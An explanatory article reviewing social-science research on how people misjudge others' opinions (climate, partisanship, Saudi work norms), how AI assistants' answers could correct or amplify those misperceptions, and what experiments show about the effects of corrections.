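# Do AI assistants correct or amplify people's misperceptions of what others believe?

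## What does it mean to misperceive what others believe?

People are often wrong about what other people think. Social psychologists described the problem about a century ago, and economists and political scientists have since measured it on subjects from immigration to income. People can now ask a chatbot what the public thinks, or what supporters of the other party think, and may come away better or worse informed.

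One of the largest measured cases concerns climate change. For the Global Climate Change Survey, the polling company Gallup interviewed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022. Asked whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, 69% said yes. Interviewers also asked them to guess how many out of 100 other respondents in their country would be willing to pay, and the average guess was 43.

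The 69% is a first-order opinion, which is what people tell a survey they themselves think. The 43% is a second-order belief, which is what people believe others think. The difference between the two is the perception gap, and here people guess 26 percentage points too low. Both percentages are world averages weighted by population. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide*, weighted every country equally and found an average gap of 28.7 points. The gap was about 12 points in Thailand, 28 in Germany and 44 in Guinea.

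Individual guesses varied around the average of 43. About 81% of respondents guessed too low for their own country, and 73% were more than ten points too low. The rest were close or too high. This variation matters a good deal when an assistant gives everyone the same answer.

### What counts as the truth

A guess can only be wrong against some standard. For some beliefs about others, such as the racial make-up of a country, the standard is a census count. Opinions have no such count, so *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022), a review of 81 papers, takes the truth about a group's opinions to be whatever the group reports, for example its average answer in a survey. The review allows for noise by treating a guess as correct if it falls within half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread) of that figure. Under any sensible rule of this kind, a person who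 guesses 66% when the survey result is 69% has not misperceived the group's opinion.

Reported opinion may not match what people would actually do, so treating it as the truth can mislead. Some of the 69% who said they would give 1% of their income every month may have said so only because nobody was about to collect the money. A sceptic who guessed 43% may have been estimating how many people would really pay, in which case part of the gap reflects distrust of survey answers. The answers do carry some information about behaviour. In a separate American sample, people who said they would give 1% of their income also gave more to a climate charity when they had a real donation to decide on. But that does not show that 69% of the world would pay every month. For most opinions a good survey is still the best standard there is, and its wording and date should be reported with the figure.

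### Three related ideas

A meta-perception is a second-order belief about how another group sees one's own, such as a Democrat's estimate of how much Republicans dislike Democrats. *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared such estimates with the feelings the other party reported. At least 70% of people in each party overestimated how much the other side disliked and dehumanized them, according to an announcement from the university where some of the researchers worked (Annenberg School for Communication, *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*). A person can make this mistake and still know what the other party thinks about taxes.

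Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most people in a group misjudge what most of the group privately thinks. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes one of the earliest examples, from a student survey that the psychologist Daniel Katz carried out around 1930. Most white members of college fraternities told him that they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but they kept voting to exclude minorities because they thought most other members objected. The term applies only when the error is shared across the group, not when a single member misjudges the others. The climate survey is another example, since a majority of the world's people would pay but the average guess puts their share below half.

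False consensus is the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own view. In *The “False Consensus Effect”*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight (60%) agreed. Each student then estimated what percentage of their peers would agree. The average estimate was 62% among students who had agreed and 33% among those who had refused, so each group thought most people would choose as it had. The students who agreed were almost exactly right, but the evidence for false consensus is the 29-point difference between the two estimates, which doesn't depend on the true figure.

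Pluralistic ignorance and false consensus can occur together, even though the first has people believing they are alone and the second has them believing they have company. Pluralistic ignorance is an error in the group's average guess, while false consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their guesses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 69% who would pay for climate action guess on average that 50% would pay, and that the 31% who would not pay guess 28%. The overall average is then 43%, and both groups guess far too low, but the willing still guess higher than the unwilling. A similar pattern appears in the real data, where people who would pay tend to give higher estimates of how many others would. Powdthavee and Geiger describe this as social projection with a downward bias, meaning that people start from their own view and then adjust their estimate of others downward.

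### Assistants, and how many people consult them

A language model is a computer program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next in a passage, which lets it write new text piece by piece. An assistant is a conversational product that runs on such a model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Developers turn the raw model into an assistant through post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves in conversation, including how freely it discusses politics. Many assistants can also search the web, so an answer about public opinion may rest on a poll the assistant has just retrieved or on whatever polls, news stories and arguments were in the training text. Users may have no easy way to tell which.

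ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its consumer product lead, Adam Fry, in Big Technology's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google’s* (2026). Far fewer people use assistants to follow public affairs. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of respondents to its international survey use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest age group. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. In the United States, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 adults in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, and 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com.

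Surveys of this kind depend on what people remember and admit to. Records of actual conversations avoid that problem, and Anthropic has released summary statistics on conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. According to Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, about half a percent of the American conversations were about politics, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political requests ended in an explanation, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation. Some of those explanations could easily be about what other people think, but the released categories are too coarse to show it. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often users ask an assistant what the public or some group believes.

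A count of the questions users ask about public opinion would miss many of the times an assistant describes it. A user who wants help with a letter to a conservative uncle, or an explanation of why a carbon tax failed, will probably get claims about public opinion without asking for them.

### Figures, descriptions and voices

An assistant can convey public opinion in three ways, illustrated here with invented answers to the climate question. The most direct is to state a figure, such as "About 55% of people would give 1% of their income." Anyone can check that against the survey and see that it is 14 points too low.

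An assistant can also describe a group without giving a number. After reading "Most people care about the climate, but few are willing to pay for it", someone who had guessed that 60% were willing might well lower the guess to 30%. Different readers will take words such as "few", "many" and "a growing number" to mean different percentages. A true description can also mislead. "Many people would refuse to pay" is correct, because roughly three in ten people in the survey would, but a reader who hears nothing about the other seven may draw the wrong conclusion.

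Finally, an assistant can speak as a member of the group, which researchers call persona prompting. A user might ask it to answer as "a 45-year-old Republican" would, out of curiosity or to rehearse an argument. The persona says yes or no and gives its reasons, but a single person's answer can't show that 69% of a group is willing to pay. If the persona says no every time, the user won't learn from it that some real Republicans would have said yes.

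Only a stated figure can be checked directly against a survey, but all three may change what the user believes about the group. A definition that covers all three therefore has to be based on the user's beliefs.

### Correcting and amplifying

The user guesses the survey figure before and after the conversation. The error in each guess is its distance from the survey figure, whether the guess is too high or too low. The assistant corrects the user's misperception if the error is smaller after the conversation than before, and amplifies it if the error is larger. If the error is the same, the assistant has done neither.

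Suppose t = 69, as in the climate survey, and an assistant tells every user that the figure is 55%. The table shows three invented users, one of them twice.

| Guess before (u) | The user's response to "55%" | Guess after (v) | Error before | Error after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | accepts it fully | 55 | 26 | 14 | corrects |
| 65 | accepts it fully | 55 | 4 | 14 | amplifies |
| 80 | accepts it fully | 55 | 11 | 14 | amplifies |
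| 80 | goes halfway | 67.5 | 11 | 1.5 | corrects |

The same inaccurate answer helps the user who started at 43% and harms the one who started at 65%. When users accept the answer outright, the assistant corrects their misperception if its own error is smaller than theirs. An answer of 55% is 14 points below the true figure of 69%, so it helps anyone who started below 55% or above 83% and harms anyone who started in between.

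Most people do not fully accept what they hear, and the last two rows show how this affects the result. The user who began at 80 ends up worse off by trusting the assistant completely but much better off by trusting it halfway, because the guess and the answer lie on opposite sides of the truth and a compromise between them lands near it. For the user who began at 65, the answer lies on the same side of the truth but further out, so any step towards it is a step away from 69. Only an exactly correct answer reduces the error of every user who moves towards it without overshooting. Even then, a user who does not believe it stays put, and one who reacts against it ends up further from the truth.

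So whether an assistant corrects or amplifies misperceptions depends not only on its accuracy but also on where its users start and how far they move. Averages can hide this. Of the users who began at 43 and 65, one ends up 12 points closer to the truth and the other 10 points further from it, yet their average guess only moves from 54 to 55.

The definition doesn't account for confidence. If a user guesses 43%, asks an assistant, and is told "about 43%", the definition registers no change, but the user may now hold the wrong belief much more firmly because they checked it. The definition also doesn't account for the direction of the error. If the true figure is 69%, a user who moves from 65% to 75% goes from 4 points too low to 6 points too high, which counts as amplification because the error is larger.

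We can use the spread of people's actual guesses to estimate how an imperfect assistant would affect a population. In the climate survey, 73% of respondents guessed more than ten points too low for their own country. If an assistant gave an answer exactly ten points too low and people believed it, all of these respondents would end up closer to the survey figure, and only those whose guesses had been less than ten points off would end up further from it. If the same answer went to pollsters who already knew the figure, it could only make their beliefs less accurate.

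## How wrong are people about each other, and why?

Mistakes like those in the climate survey are common. Bursztyn and Yang had enough data from 53 of the papers in their review to work out how many respondents were roughly right on each question, meaning within half a standard deviation of the truth. A majority of respondents was right on only a fifth of the questions, and over three-quarters were wrong on more than 30% of them. The mistakes also tend to go in one direction, which careless answering alone would not explain. Only about a tenth of the papers found similar numbers of people guessing too high and too low. In the United States, more than eleven people overestimate the share of immigrants for every one who underestimates it, and in Europe the ratio is three to one.

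These figures may overstate how wrong people are about each other. Bursztyn and Yang included any paper that asked for beliefs about others, whether or not it set out to find errors, but they suspect that studies that find errors are more likely to be published. Nobody knows how accurate people are on subjects that researchers haven't studied.

People judge the beliefs of their own group somewhat more accurately than those of other groups. According to a summary of the review from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, more respondents were right about their own group than about the other group on over half of the questions that allow a comparison. Guesses about one's own group also vary less from person to person. Most of the evidence for this comes from American party politics.

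### Democrats and Republicans

*The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019), a report for the nonprofit More in Common, compared what supporters of each party believe with what the other side thinks they believe. It used data from a 2018 YouGov poll, according to the Capital Research Center (2019). VOA reported that Republicans guessed almost half of Democrats think "most police are bad people", when only 15% do. More in Common found a larger gap in a 2022 study of how Americans see their history. Democrats estimated that 35% of Republicans agree that Americans have a responsibility to learn from the past, when 93% do, according to More in Common's *What We Get Wrong About Each Other*. Because nearly all Republicans agree with that statement, Democrats had far more room to guess too low than too high.

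People are also wrong about who belongs to each party. *The Parties in our Heads* (Ahler and Sood, 2017) reports a March 2015 YouGov survey in which 1,000 Americans estimated what percentage of each party's supporters belonged to each of four groups commonly associated with that party.

| Group | Average guess (%) | Actual share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are black | 41.9 | 23.9 |
| Democrats who belong to a union | 39.3 | 10.5 |
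| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 31.7 | 6.3 |
| Democrats who are atheist or agnostic | 28.7 | 8.7 |
| Republicans who earn over $250,000 a year | 38.2 | 2.2 |
| Republicans aged 65 or older | 39.1 | 21.3 |
| Republicans who are evangelical | 41.6 | 34.3 |
| Republicans who live in the South | 40.4 | 35.7 |

Ahler and Sood found that people overestimate the share of each party's supporters who belong to certain groups by 342% on average. Much of that comes from one group, rich Republicans, whose share people guessed to be about 17 times its true size. Without that group, the average falls to 157%. The average error across all eight groups is about 20 percentage points. Supporters of each party were less accurate about the other party than about their own, though they didn't know their own well either. For example, Democrats thought that 37% of Democrats belonged to a union,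 and Republicans thought 44% did.

People seem to infer others' opinions from the groups they belong to. Ahler and Sood also analysed a 2015 poll of about 1,800 Californian partisans. Those who most overestimated how many Democrats belong to stereotypically Democratic groups put the share of Democrats who take the liberal side on policy questions 13 percentage points higher than those who overestimated least.

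Partisans overestimate how much the other side dislikes them, as Moore-Berg and colleagues found, and also how willing it is to bend democratic rules. In *Positive beliefs about cross-partisan empathy can strengthen Americans' support for democracy*, Santos, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) asked 851 partisans to rate from 0 to 100 their support for practices such as redrawing voting districts to benefit their party. Republicans averaged 39, but Democrats guessed that they would average 70. Democrats averaged 31, but Republicans guessed 64.

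Partisans also misjudge their own side's feelings. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes research by You and Lee in which people sensed more pressure from fellow partisans to hate the other party than most of those partisans would personally want. This mistake is called pluralistic ignorance, and a person could make it without being wrong about the other side.

### Voters, and the politicians who misread them

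*Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) examined whether people in positions of influence judge public opinion more accurately than the public does. It used six surveys covering ordinary people in the United States and China and political and intellectual elites in the United States. Every group's guesses, including the elites', leaned towards its members' own views, and every group tended to underestimate how many others held pro-climate positions.

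Politicians make a related mistake across a range of issues. In 2018 the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron reported that American politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. According to Fornaro (2025), in *Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens*, other researchers have since found the same bias among senior congressional staff and among politicians in other Western democracies. One suggested reason is that conservative voters contact their representatives more often, so politicians who judge opinion by letters and phone calls are relying on an unrepresentative sample.

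Fornaro tested whether ordinary citizens share the bias by surveying 1,536 American adults about abortion in February 2023, some months after the Supreme Court had removed the constitutional right to it. They do, but only slightly, even on this bitterly contested subject. Respondents rated the public's support for abortion access in seven circumstances, and then their own, on a scale from −3 to 3. The largest gap was for a woman who is not married, where actual support averaged 0.11 and perceived support −0.07. This gap is small, but it means respondents perceived slight opposition where there was slight support. They did not significantly underestimate support when the pregnancy resulted from rape, or when the woman wanted an abortion for any reason at all.

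### Why people guess wrong

Researchers have measured these errors far more often than they have explained them. *Why partisans feel hated* makes this criticism of research on American partisans. The proposed explanations are compatible with one another, and Bursztyn and Yang conclude that most existing studies cannot distinguish between them.

**Projection.** People who guess at others' opinions by starting from their own tend to adjust too little, according to psychological work that Mildenberger and Tingley cite. In Fornaro's survey, most of the underestimate of support for abortion came from respondents who called themselves "pro-life". They knew that their own views were more extreme than the average, but evidently not by how much.

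*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* reports a cruder form of projection in people's answers to questions about what words for animals and politicians mean to them. Participants tended to expect about two-thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true share was close to nothing or as high as 80%. If people answered the climate question the same way, the 69% who would pay would guess that 67% of people would, the 31% who would not pay would guess 33%, and the average guess would be about 56%. Projection can therefore make a population underestimate its own majority, even though everyone in it expects to be in the majority. In this example, the average guess is 13 points too low, which is half of the actual gap, so something else has to account for the rest.

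A trait comes to stand for a group when it is much more common inside the group than outside. Suppose 6% of Democrats and 2% of everyone else are gay (the 2% is invented). Being gay is then three times as common among Democrats, so it may come to mind when someone pictures a Democrat, although 94% of Democrats are not gay. Ahler and Sood think this is why people overestimate how many of each party's supporters have its stereotypical traits. It would also explain why people underestimate how many supporters don't fit the stereotype. In one of their experiments, participants thought 19% of Republicans earned under $50,000 a year, when the true share was 41%.

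The Becker Friedman Institute's summary suggests that stereotypes and projection fit together because people tend to assume that members of their own group are like them and that members of the other group are the opposite. The second assumption doesn't apply when the question is about one's whole country, because there is no other group. Stereotypes therefore explain errors about political opponents better than they explain the climate gap.

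**News coverage.** Few people know a representative set of the other party's supporters, so most of what they learn about them comes from the media. Ahler and Sood found that people who followed the news closely gave less accurate answers about seven of their eight groups. The exception was rich Republicans, and the researchers point out that journalists were often writing about "the 1%" at the time. More in Common's *The Perception Gap* reports that in the 2018 poll, audiences of Breitbart and Rush Limbaugh's radio show had larger perception gaps, as did readers of the liberal Huffington Post and Daily Kos. The traditional television networks ABC, NBC and CBS were the only source associated with a better understanding of other Americans.

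None of this proves that the coverage caused the errors, because people who already think the worst of their opponents may choose news that agrees with them. The proposed mechanism is still plausible. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* gives the example of Democrats who watched some Republicans storm the Capitol after the 2020 election and inferred that many Republican voters held anti-democratic values. The event was news because most Republicans were not behaving that way. Social media adds a further distortion, since the people who post most about politics are also atypical.

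**Repeated false claims.** People are more inclined to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Misinformation Distorts Perceived Social Consensus, and Interventions Help Correct It* finds a similar effect on beliefs about what others believe, in experiments with 6,273 Americans. Seeing a false claim made participants think that more people believed it, and this effect was as large as the one on their own belief. Participants also overestimated how many people believe false statements, but not true ones. The experiments tested beliefs about facts, not political opinions, so they do not directly explain the climate gap or the errors about parties. They do show that seeing a claim can make it seem popular, even without any information about how many people believe it.

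### How much of the gap is real?

The true shares in Ahler and Sood's survey range from 2% to 36%, but the average guesses all lie between 29% and 42%. Respondents who knew nothing about the parties and guessed about a third each time would have produced similar averages.

*Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) examines why people misjudge the size of groups. Americans guess, for example, that over 20% of the population is LGBT, when surveys from the period put the figure closer to 3%. People overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones on all sorts of subjects, which counts against explaining the error by fear or resentment of the group, or by seeing too much of it on television. Another explanation is that people who are unsure of a figure blend what they have noticed with a general expectation about how big groups are. In a simplified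 version, someone whose experience suggests 4%, and who gives a third of the weight to a general expectation of 50%, will answer 19%. If their experience suggests 96%, they will answer 81%.

*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) applies the same account to Americans' estimates of black, Latino, Muslim, Jewish and other populations. In *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, Weisberg says the 2017 paper's data show no sign of a bias specific to the subject once the general bias is taken into account. When a claim spread on social media that the average American thinks 21% of the population is transgender, StatsChat's *Estimating rare proportions* (2025) said the average person obviously does not believe this. On this view, respondents did write down such figures, but the figures are a poor measure of what they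 think.

The objection is strong against any large overestimate of a small group, but much weaker where guesses cross the middle of the scale. A pull towards 50% can lower a true figure of 69% to 55%, but not to 43%, the average climate guess. It also cannot explain why Democrats guessed 35% when the true figure for Republicans' views on history was 93%. The pull could produce such guesses only if people's general expectation were well below half, and expecting that few people will pay for climate action, or that few Republicans want to learn from the past, is itself a misperception. The police example is harder to defend as a misperception, because a blend could turn a true figure of 15% into a guess just under 50%, though only if people gave almost no weight to anything they knew about Democrats.

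Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, use the same reasoning in a reply to Guay and colleagues. In their experiments, participants looked at sets of black and white faces, then estimated what share were black. When the true share was 45%, the average estimate was above 50%. When the minority was 25%, participants overestimated it more if it was black than if it was white, which a general habit in estimating percentages does not predict. Kardosh and Sklar think people are more likely to notice and remember minorities, but they accept that the general habit also contributes.

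Ahler and Sood ran their own checks in an online experiment with nearly 400 people. Some participants had to divide each party into groups that added up to 100%, to stop them treating the percentages as loose impressions of size. This lowered the guess for the share of Democrats who are black from 36% to 28%, close to the true 24%, and it did almost as much for evangelical Republicans. For the other six groups, it made no reliable difference or made the answers worse. Showing other participants each group's share of the population before they guessed its share of the party did not improve their answers. Paying for accurate answers made no difference, so people were probably not inflating the figures to insult a party they disliked. People also guessed that these groups made up a larger share of the party than of the country. That difference is the best evidence that they hold a distorted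 idea of the parties in particular, and it is much stronger evidence than the size of the errors alone.

It is also unclear whom respondents have in mind. Asked about "Republicans", someone may think of a senator or an activist rather than a neighbour who votes Republican and seldom mentions it. Druckman, Klar and colleagues (2022) argue in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that vague survey questions encourage this and so exaggerate how hostile Americans are to the other party's voters. They write that party labels call up "stereotypes of engaged ideologues". A respondent might be right about activists but appear wrong because their guess is compared with a survey of a different group.

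Ahler and Sood found little sign that their respondents were thinking of party elites, and the guesses would have been wrong for elites too. In the survey by Santos and colleagues, guesses about the average opponent were about 30 points above the answers of even the strongest partisans, so picturing a committed supporter would not explain them. Picturing a politician might still explain them, because the researchers took their list of undemocratic practices from things politicians had done. The objection that respondents were not picturing the average party member is therefore weaker for the errors about who belongs to each party than for the errors about what opponents would do to win.

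How the question is asked matters too. Most studies ask for a single figure, such as where the average Democrat stands on gun control. In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl (2024) instead gave people 20 tokens and asked them to place each one where they thought a Democrat or a Republican would stand on an 11-point scale. The five studies covered abortion, border control and guns, and had 9,405 participants. In the sample built to resemble the American public, people were about as likely to underestimate as to overestimate how extreme the average partisan was. Participants tended to place the extreme tokens first, which suggests that a quick single answer reflects the first examples that come to mind.

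Using tokens did not eliminate the exaggeration everywhere. In one online sample, people who gave single figures put the parties about 6 points apart and people who placed tokens put them about 5 apart, when the true distance was between 3 and 3.7. There is much stronger evidence that partisans underestimate how much opinions vary within each party. They thought opinions varied less than half as much as they do, and they were nearly as wrong about their own party as about the other. Someone can know the average Republican's position on abortion without knowing how many Republicans disagree with it.

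The survey answers used as the truth may also be wrong. Partisans may support undemocratic practices more than they admit, and their opponents may have noticed. Santos and colleagues doubt this because their respondents admitted to a fair amount of support, and the gaps between perceived and reported support were too large for a little dishonesty to explain. Careless answering probably has the opposite effect. When few people hold a view, random answers mostly add to its apparent support, which makes an overestimate by the other side look smaller than it is. *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of support for political violence and for breaking democratic norms, excluded people who failed an attention check because inattention can distort the results.

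Many of these beliefs are also unstable. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills* (Dias, Aarslew and colleagues, 2024) used repeated surveys of 9,810 American partisans between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023. According to a news summary of the research, *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), a person's estimate of how much the other party supported political violence or undemocratic practices often moved by 16 to 23 percentage points between surveys. Hostility was much more stable. The researchers conclude that people hold these perceptions weakly and that the perceptions are unlikely to be a major cause of the hostility.

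The average error remains even when individual answers are unstable. Random swings largely cancel out in a big sample, so an average that is still 30 points too high shows that the group as a whole overestimates. But a single answer is weak evidence of what any one person believes. Many respondents probably have no settled figure in mind and make one up when surveyed. Bursztyn and Yang note that in the few studies that also measured confidence, the more confident respondents were more often right, so many of the wrong guesses may be weakly held.

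## What happens when people are told the true figures?

Learning a survey result can change what people believe about others, what they think themselves, and what they do. Someone who thought 43% of people would pay for climate action may learn that the figure is 69% without becoming more willing to pay. Or they may become more willing but still not pay. An assistant that changes only people's beliefs about others has corrected the misperception, but much of the interest in corrections comes from the hope that they will also change attitudes and behaviour.

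Corrections change people's beliefs more easily than their attitudes or behaviour. In Bursztyn and Yang's review, attempts to correct misperceptions generally worked. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, large changes in behaviour appeared mostly in studies that measured it straight after the correction. Research on fact-checking shows a similar pattern. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments run in the last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, and some of the improvement lasted, but attitudes hardly changed.

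The same thing seems to happen with climate change. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* describes a trial in several countries of a message about how widely the public agrees on climate change. Most of the outcomes did not change. The researchers then ran a small follow-up with 219 Brazilians to test whether people had not believed the message or had believed it and it made no difference. In Brazil 88% of people shared the consensus view, but the average guess was about 21 points too low. Participants who saw the message guessed 10.8 points higher than those who saw a different one, which closes about half the gap. The message did change beliefs, at least in Brazil, so most outcomes probably stayed the same because the change in beliefs did not affect them.

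### Saudi men and their neighbours

The best evidence that a correction can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands have traditionally had the final say on whether their wives take a job. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports on a study of 500 married men aged 18 to 35, who came to a hotel in Riyadh in October 2017 in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that 63% of the others in the room agreed.

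The researchers then showed half of the men, chosen at random, a chart of how many people in their session had agreed. Afterward, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had seen the chart, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who had not.

Three to five months later, the survey company reached about three-quarters of the men again by phone. Among those who had not seen the chart, 6% said their wife had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 16% of those who had. For interviews, the shares were 1% and 6%. For having such a job, they were 7% and 9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All these figures rely on the husbands' own reports. It's also hard to know how much of the later effect came from the changed belief and how much from the job service, which more of the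 men in the chart group had chosen.

The corrected belief had partly lasted. When asked about people in their neighbourhood, men who had seen the chart guessed that 57% supported women working outside the home, while the other men guessed 44%. But 57% is still far below the support shown on the charts. The men who had seen them had either drifted back towards their old view or doubted that the men in the room were typical of the neighbourhood.

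Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask the men for their own opinions again after the correction, but most had favoured women working from the start. The researchers suggest that many men wanted their wives to be able to work but feared other men's disapproval. If so, the correction changed behaviour by easing that fear, and nobody had to change his mind. Among men who had guessed too low (or, in a few cases, correctly), the chart raised sign-ups from 21% to 34%. Among those who had guessed too high, sign-ups went from 31% to 28%, a change too small to mean much. This pattern fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant either.

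To check whether the men had exaggerated their support to please the researchers, the team surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country. They gave half of them a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal his view on any one statement. Estimated support was 80% with this method and 82% when men answered directly.

The team also tried the correction on women. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 female jobseekers a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first learned that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share choosing the mall job from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to do it from 15% to 26%.

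The 82% figure, however, measures only whether people think women should be allowed to work. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women working. Their answers followed a markedly different pattern on questions about how a woman's job affects her family. Telling a man the 82% figure therefore does not tell him what his neighbours think of mothers who work.

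A 2026 study of climate messages, *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, found that social norm messages did not work better where norms are strict, as they are in Saudi Arabia. In one message, people guessed what share of their country considers climate change a global emergency and then saw the real share.

Effects on behaviour are usually smaller than in Riyadh. According to the review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, messages about what others do or approve of have had small effects on drinking, smoking and sexual practices. Student drinking resembles the Saudi case in that students may drink more than they would like because they overestimate how acceptable others find drinking. The same researchers write in *From beliefs to behavior* that a habit or attitude can outlive the belief that produced it, and that correcting the belief then does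 not change it.

### Corrections about political opponents

A Saudi husband may worry about what his neighbours will think of him, but a Democrat has less reason to care whether Republicans approve. If corrections about political opponents work, they have to work in another way. The usual theory is that people tolerate rule-breaking or violence by their own side as self-defence, because they expect the other side to do the same or worse. Learning that their opponents mostly reject such behaviour should therefore make them less tolerant of it.

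*Correcting Inaccurate Metaperceptions Reduces Americans’ Support for Partisan Violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of studies with 4,741 participants in total. Partisans overestimated the other side's support for violence, or willingness to engage in it, by 245% to 442%. In two experiments, the researchers showed some participants the true averages next to their own guesses. These participants then reported 29% to 44% less support for violence, or willingness to engage in it, than participants who had not seen the averages. The drop was largest among the people who had been most wrong. In the experiment with a follow-up, the difference was still there a month later. The correction did not reduce participants' dislike of the other party.

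Researchers have reported similar effects elsewhere. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes an experiment in which Jewish and Arab citizens learned that the other group overwhelmingly opposed violence between them, and became more opposed to it themselves. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* summarises work by You and Lee, who corrected partisans' exaggerated idea of how much their own side wanted them to hate the other. The correction reduced both animosity and support for violence. Their study is closer to the Saudi experiment because participants learned about the group whose approval they wanted.

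Corrections also modestly affect politicians, whose views matter more than most people's. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators’ support for undemocratic practices*, surveyed 534 state legislators in the summer of 2022. On a scale from 0 to 100, the legislators thought the other party's voters would average 48 in their support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. The public's true average was 26. Legislators who learned the other party's true figure put their own support at 7.8, compared with 11.3 among those who had only guessed. That is 31% lower, but a difference of only 3.5 points, because legislators' support was already low. Those who learned the true figure also disliked the other party less (59.6 compared with 64.4), though this difference was just short of statistical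 significance, and their support for violence was not clearly different. The survey measured these effects immediately after the correction, and fewer than 8% of invited legislators took part.

The largest test is the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, which Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues ran with 32,059 Democrats and Republicans and reported in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (2024). They asked academics and campaigners for ways to reduce dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices or support for partisan violence. They chose 25 of the 252 ideas they received, including several meant to correct misperceptions of what others believe.

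One of the corrections reduced support for undemocratic practices more than any other treatment. Participants estimated how much their political opponents supported such practices, then saw survey results showing that support was low. Their own support was 5.8 points lower than the average of 26.5 out of 100 among participants who received no treatment. Their support for violence was 1.6 points lower than the untreated average of 10.8. Another correction was a video of Democrats and Republicans finding out that the other side was less extreme than they had expected. It lowered support for undemocratic practices by 2.2 points and support for violence by 2.8.

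Corrections also reduced dislike of the other party. The video and the correction about undemocratic practices each lowered it by more than 5 points. A chatbot quiz lowered it by about 3 points. The quiz asked participants to guess where each party stands on various issues, then told them how far apart the parties really are. The four most effective treatments, which introduced people to likeable opponents or stressed an identity that both sides share, lowered dislike by 9 to 10.5 points.

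About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 of the participants again, including people who had received ten of the most effective treatments. Among treatments that had worked at first, the average effect on support for undemocratic practices had shrunk to 7% of its original size, and the average effect on support for violence to 53%. Of the ten effects on these two outcomes that they retested, only one was still statistically significant. The effects on violence may have lasted better than the significance tests suggest, because they were originally so small that half of one would be hard to detect. That would be consistent with what Mernyk and colleagues found after a month.

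### When someone disputes the figure

In most of these experiments, participants saw a survey result and nobody argued with it, which is rare in politics. *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy* (Druckman, 2022) tested what happens when somebody does. Druckman had also worked on several of the encouraging studies, including those on partisan violence and on state legislators.

His 1,384 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, first guessed how much the other party supported violence and undemocratic practices. One group then gave their own views with no correction. A second group saw the true figures first. A third saw the true figures and a short paragraph on how unreliable polls can be, including their poor performance in the 2020 election. The last group saw the true figures and contrary evidence. On violence, for example, Democrats read about a poll in which most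 Republicans said that the rioters at the Capitol on January 6, 2021 had been protecting democracy.

| What participants saw | Own support for violence (0–100) | Own support for undemocratic practices (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.9 | 27.9 |
| True figures | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| True figures and doubts about polls | 14.5 | 26.1 |
| True figures and contrary evidence | 12.8 | 24.4 |

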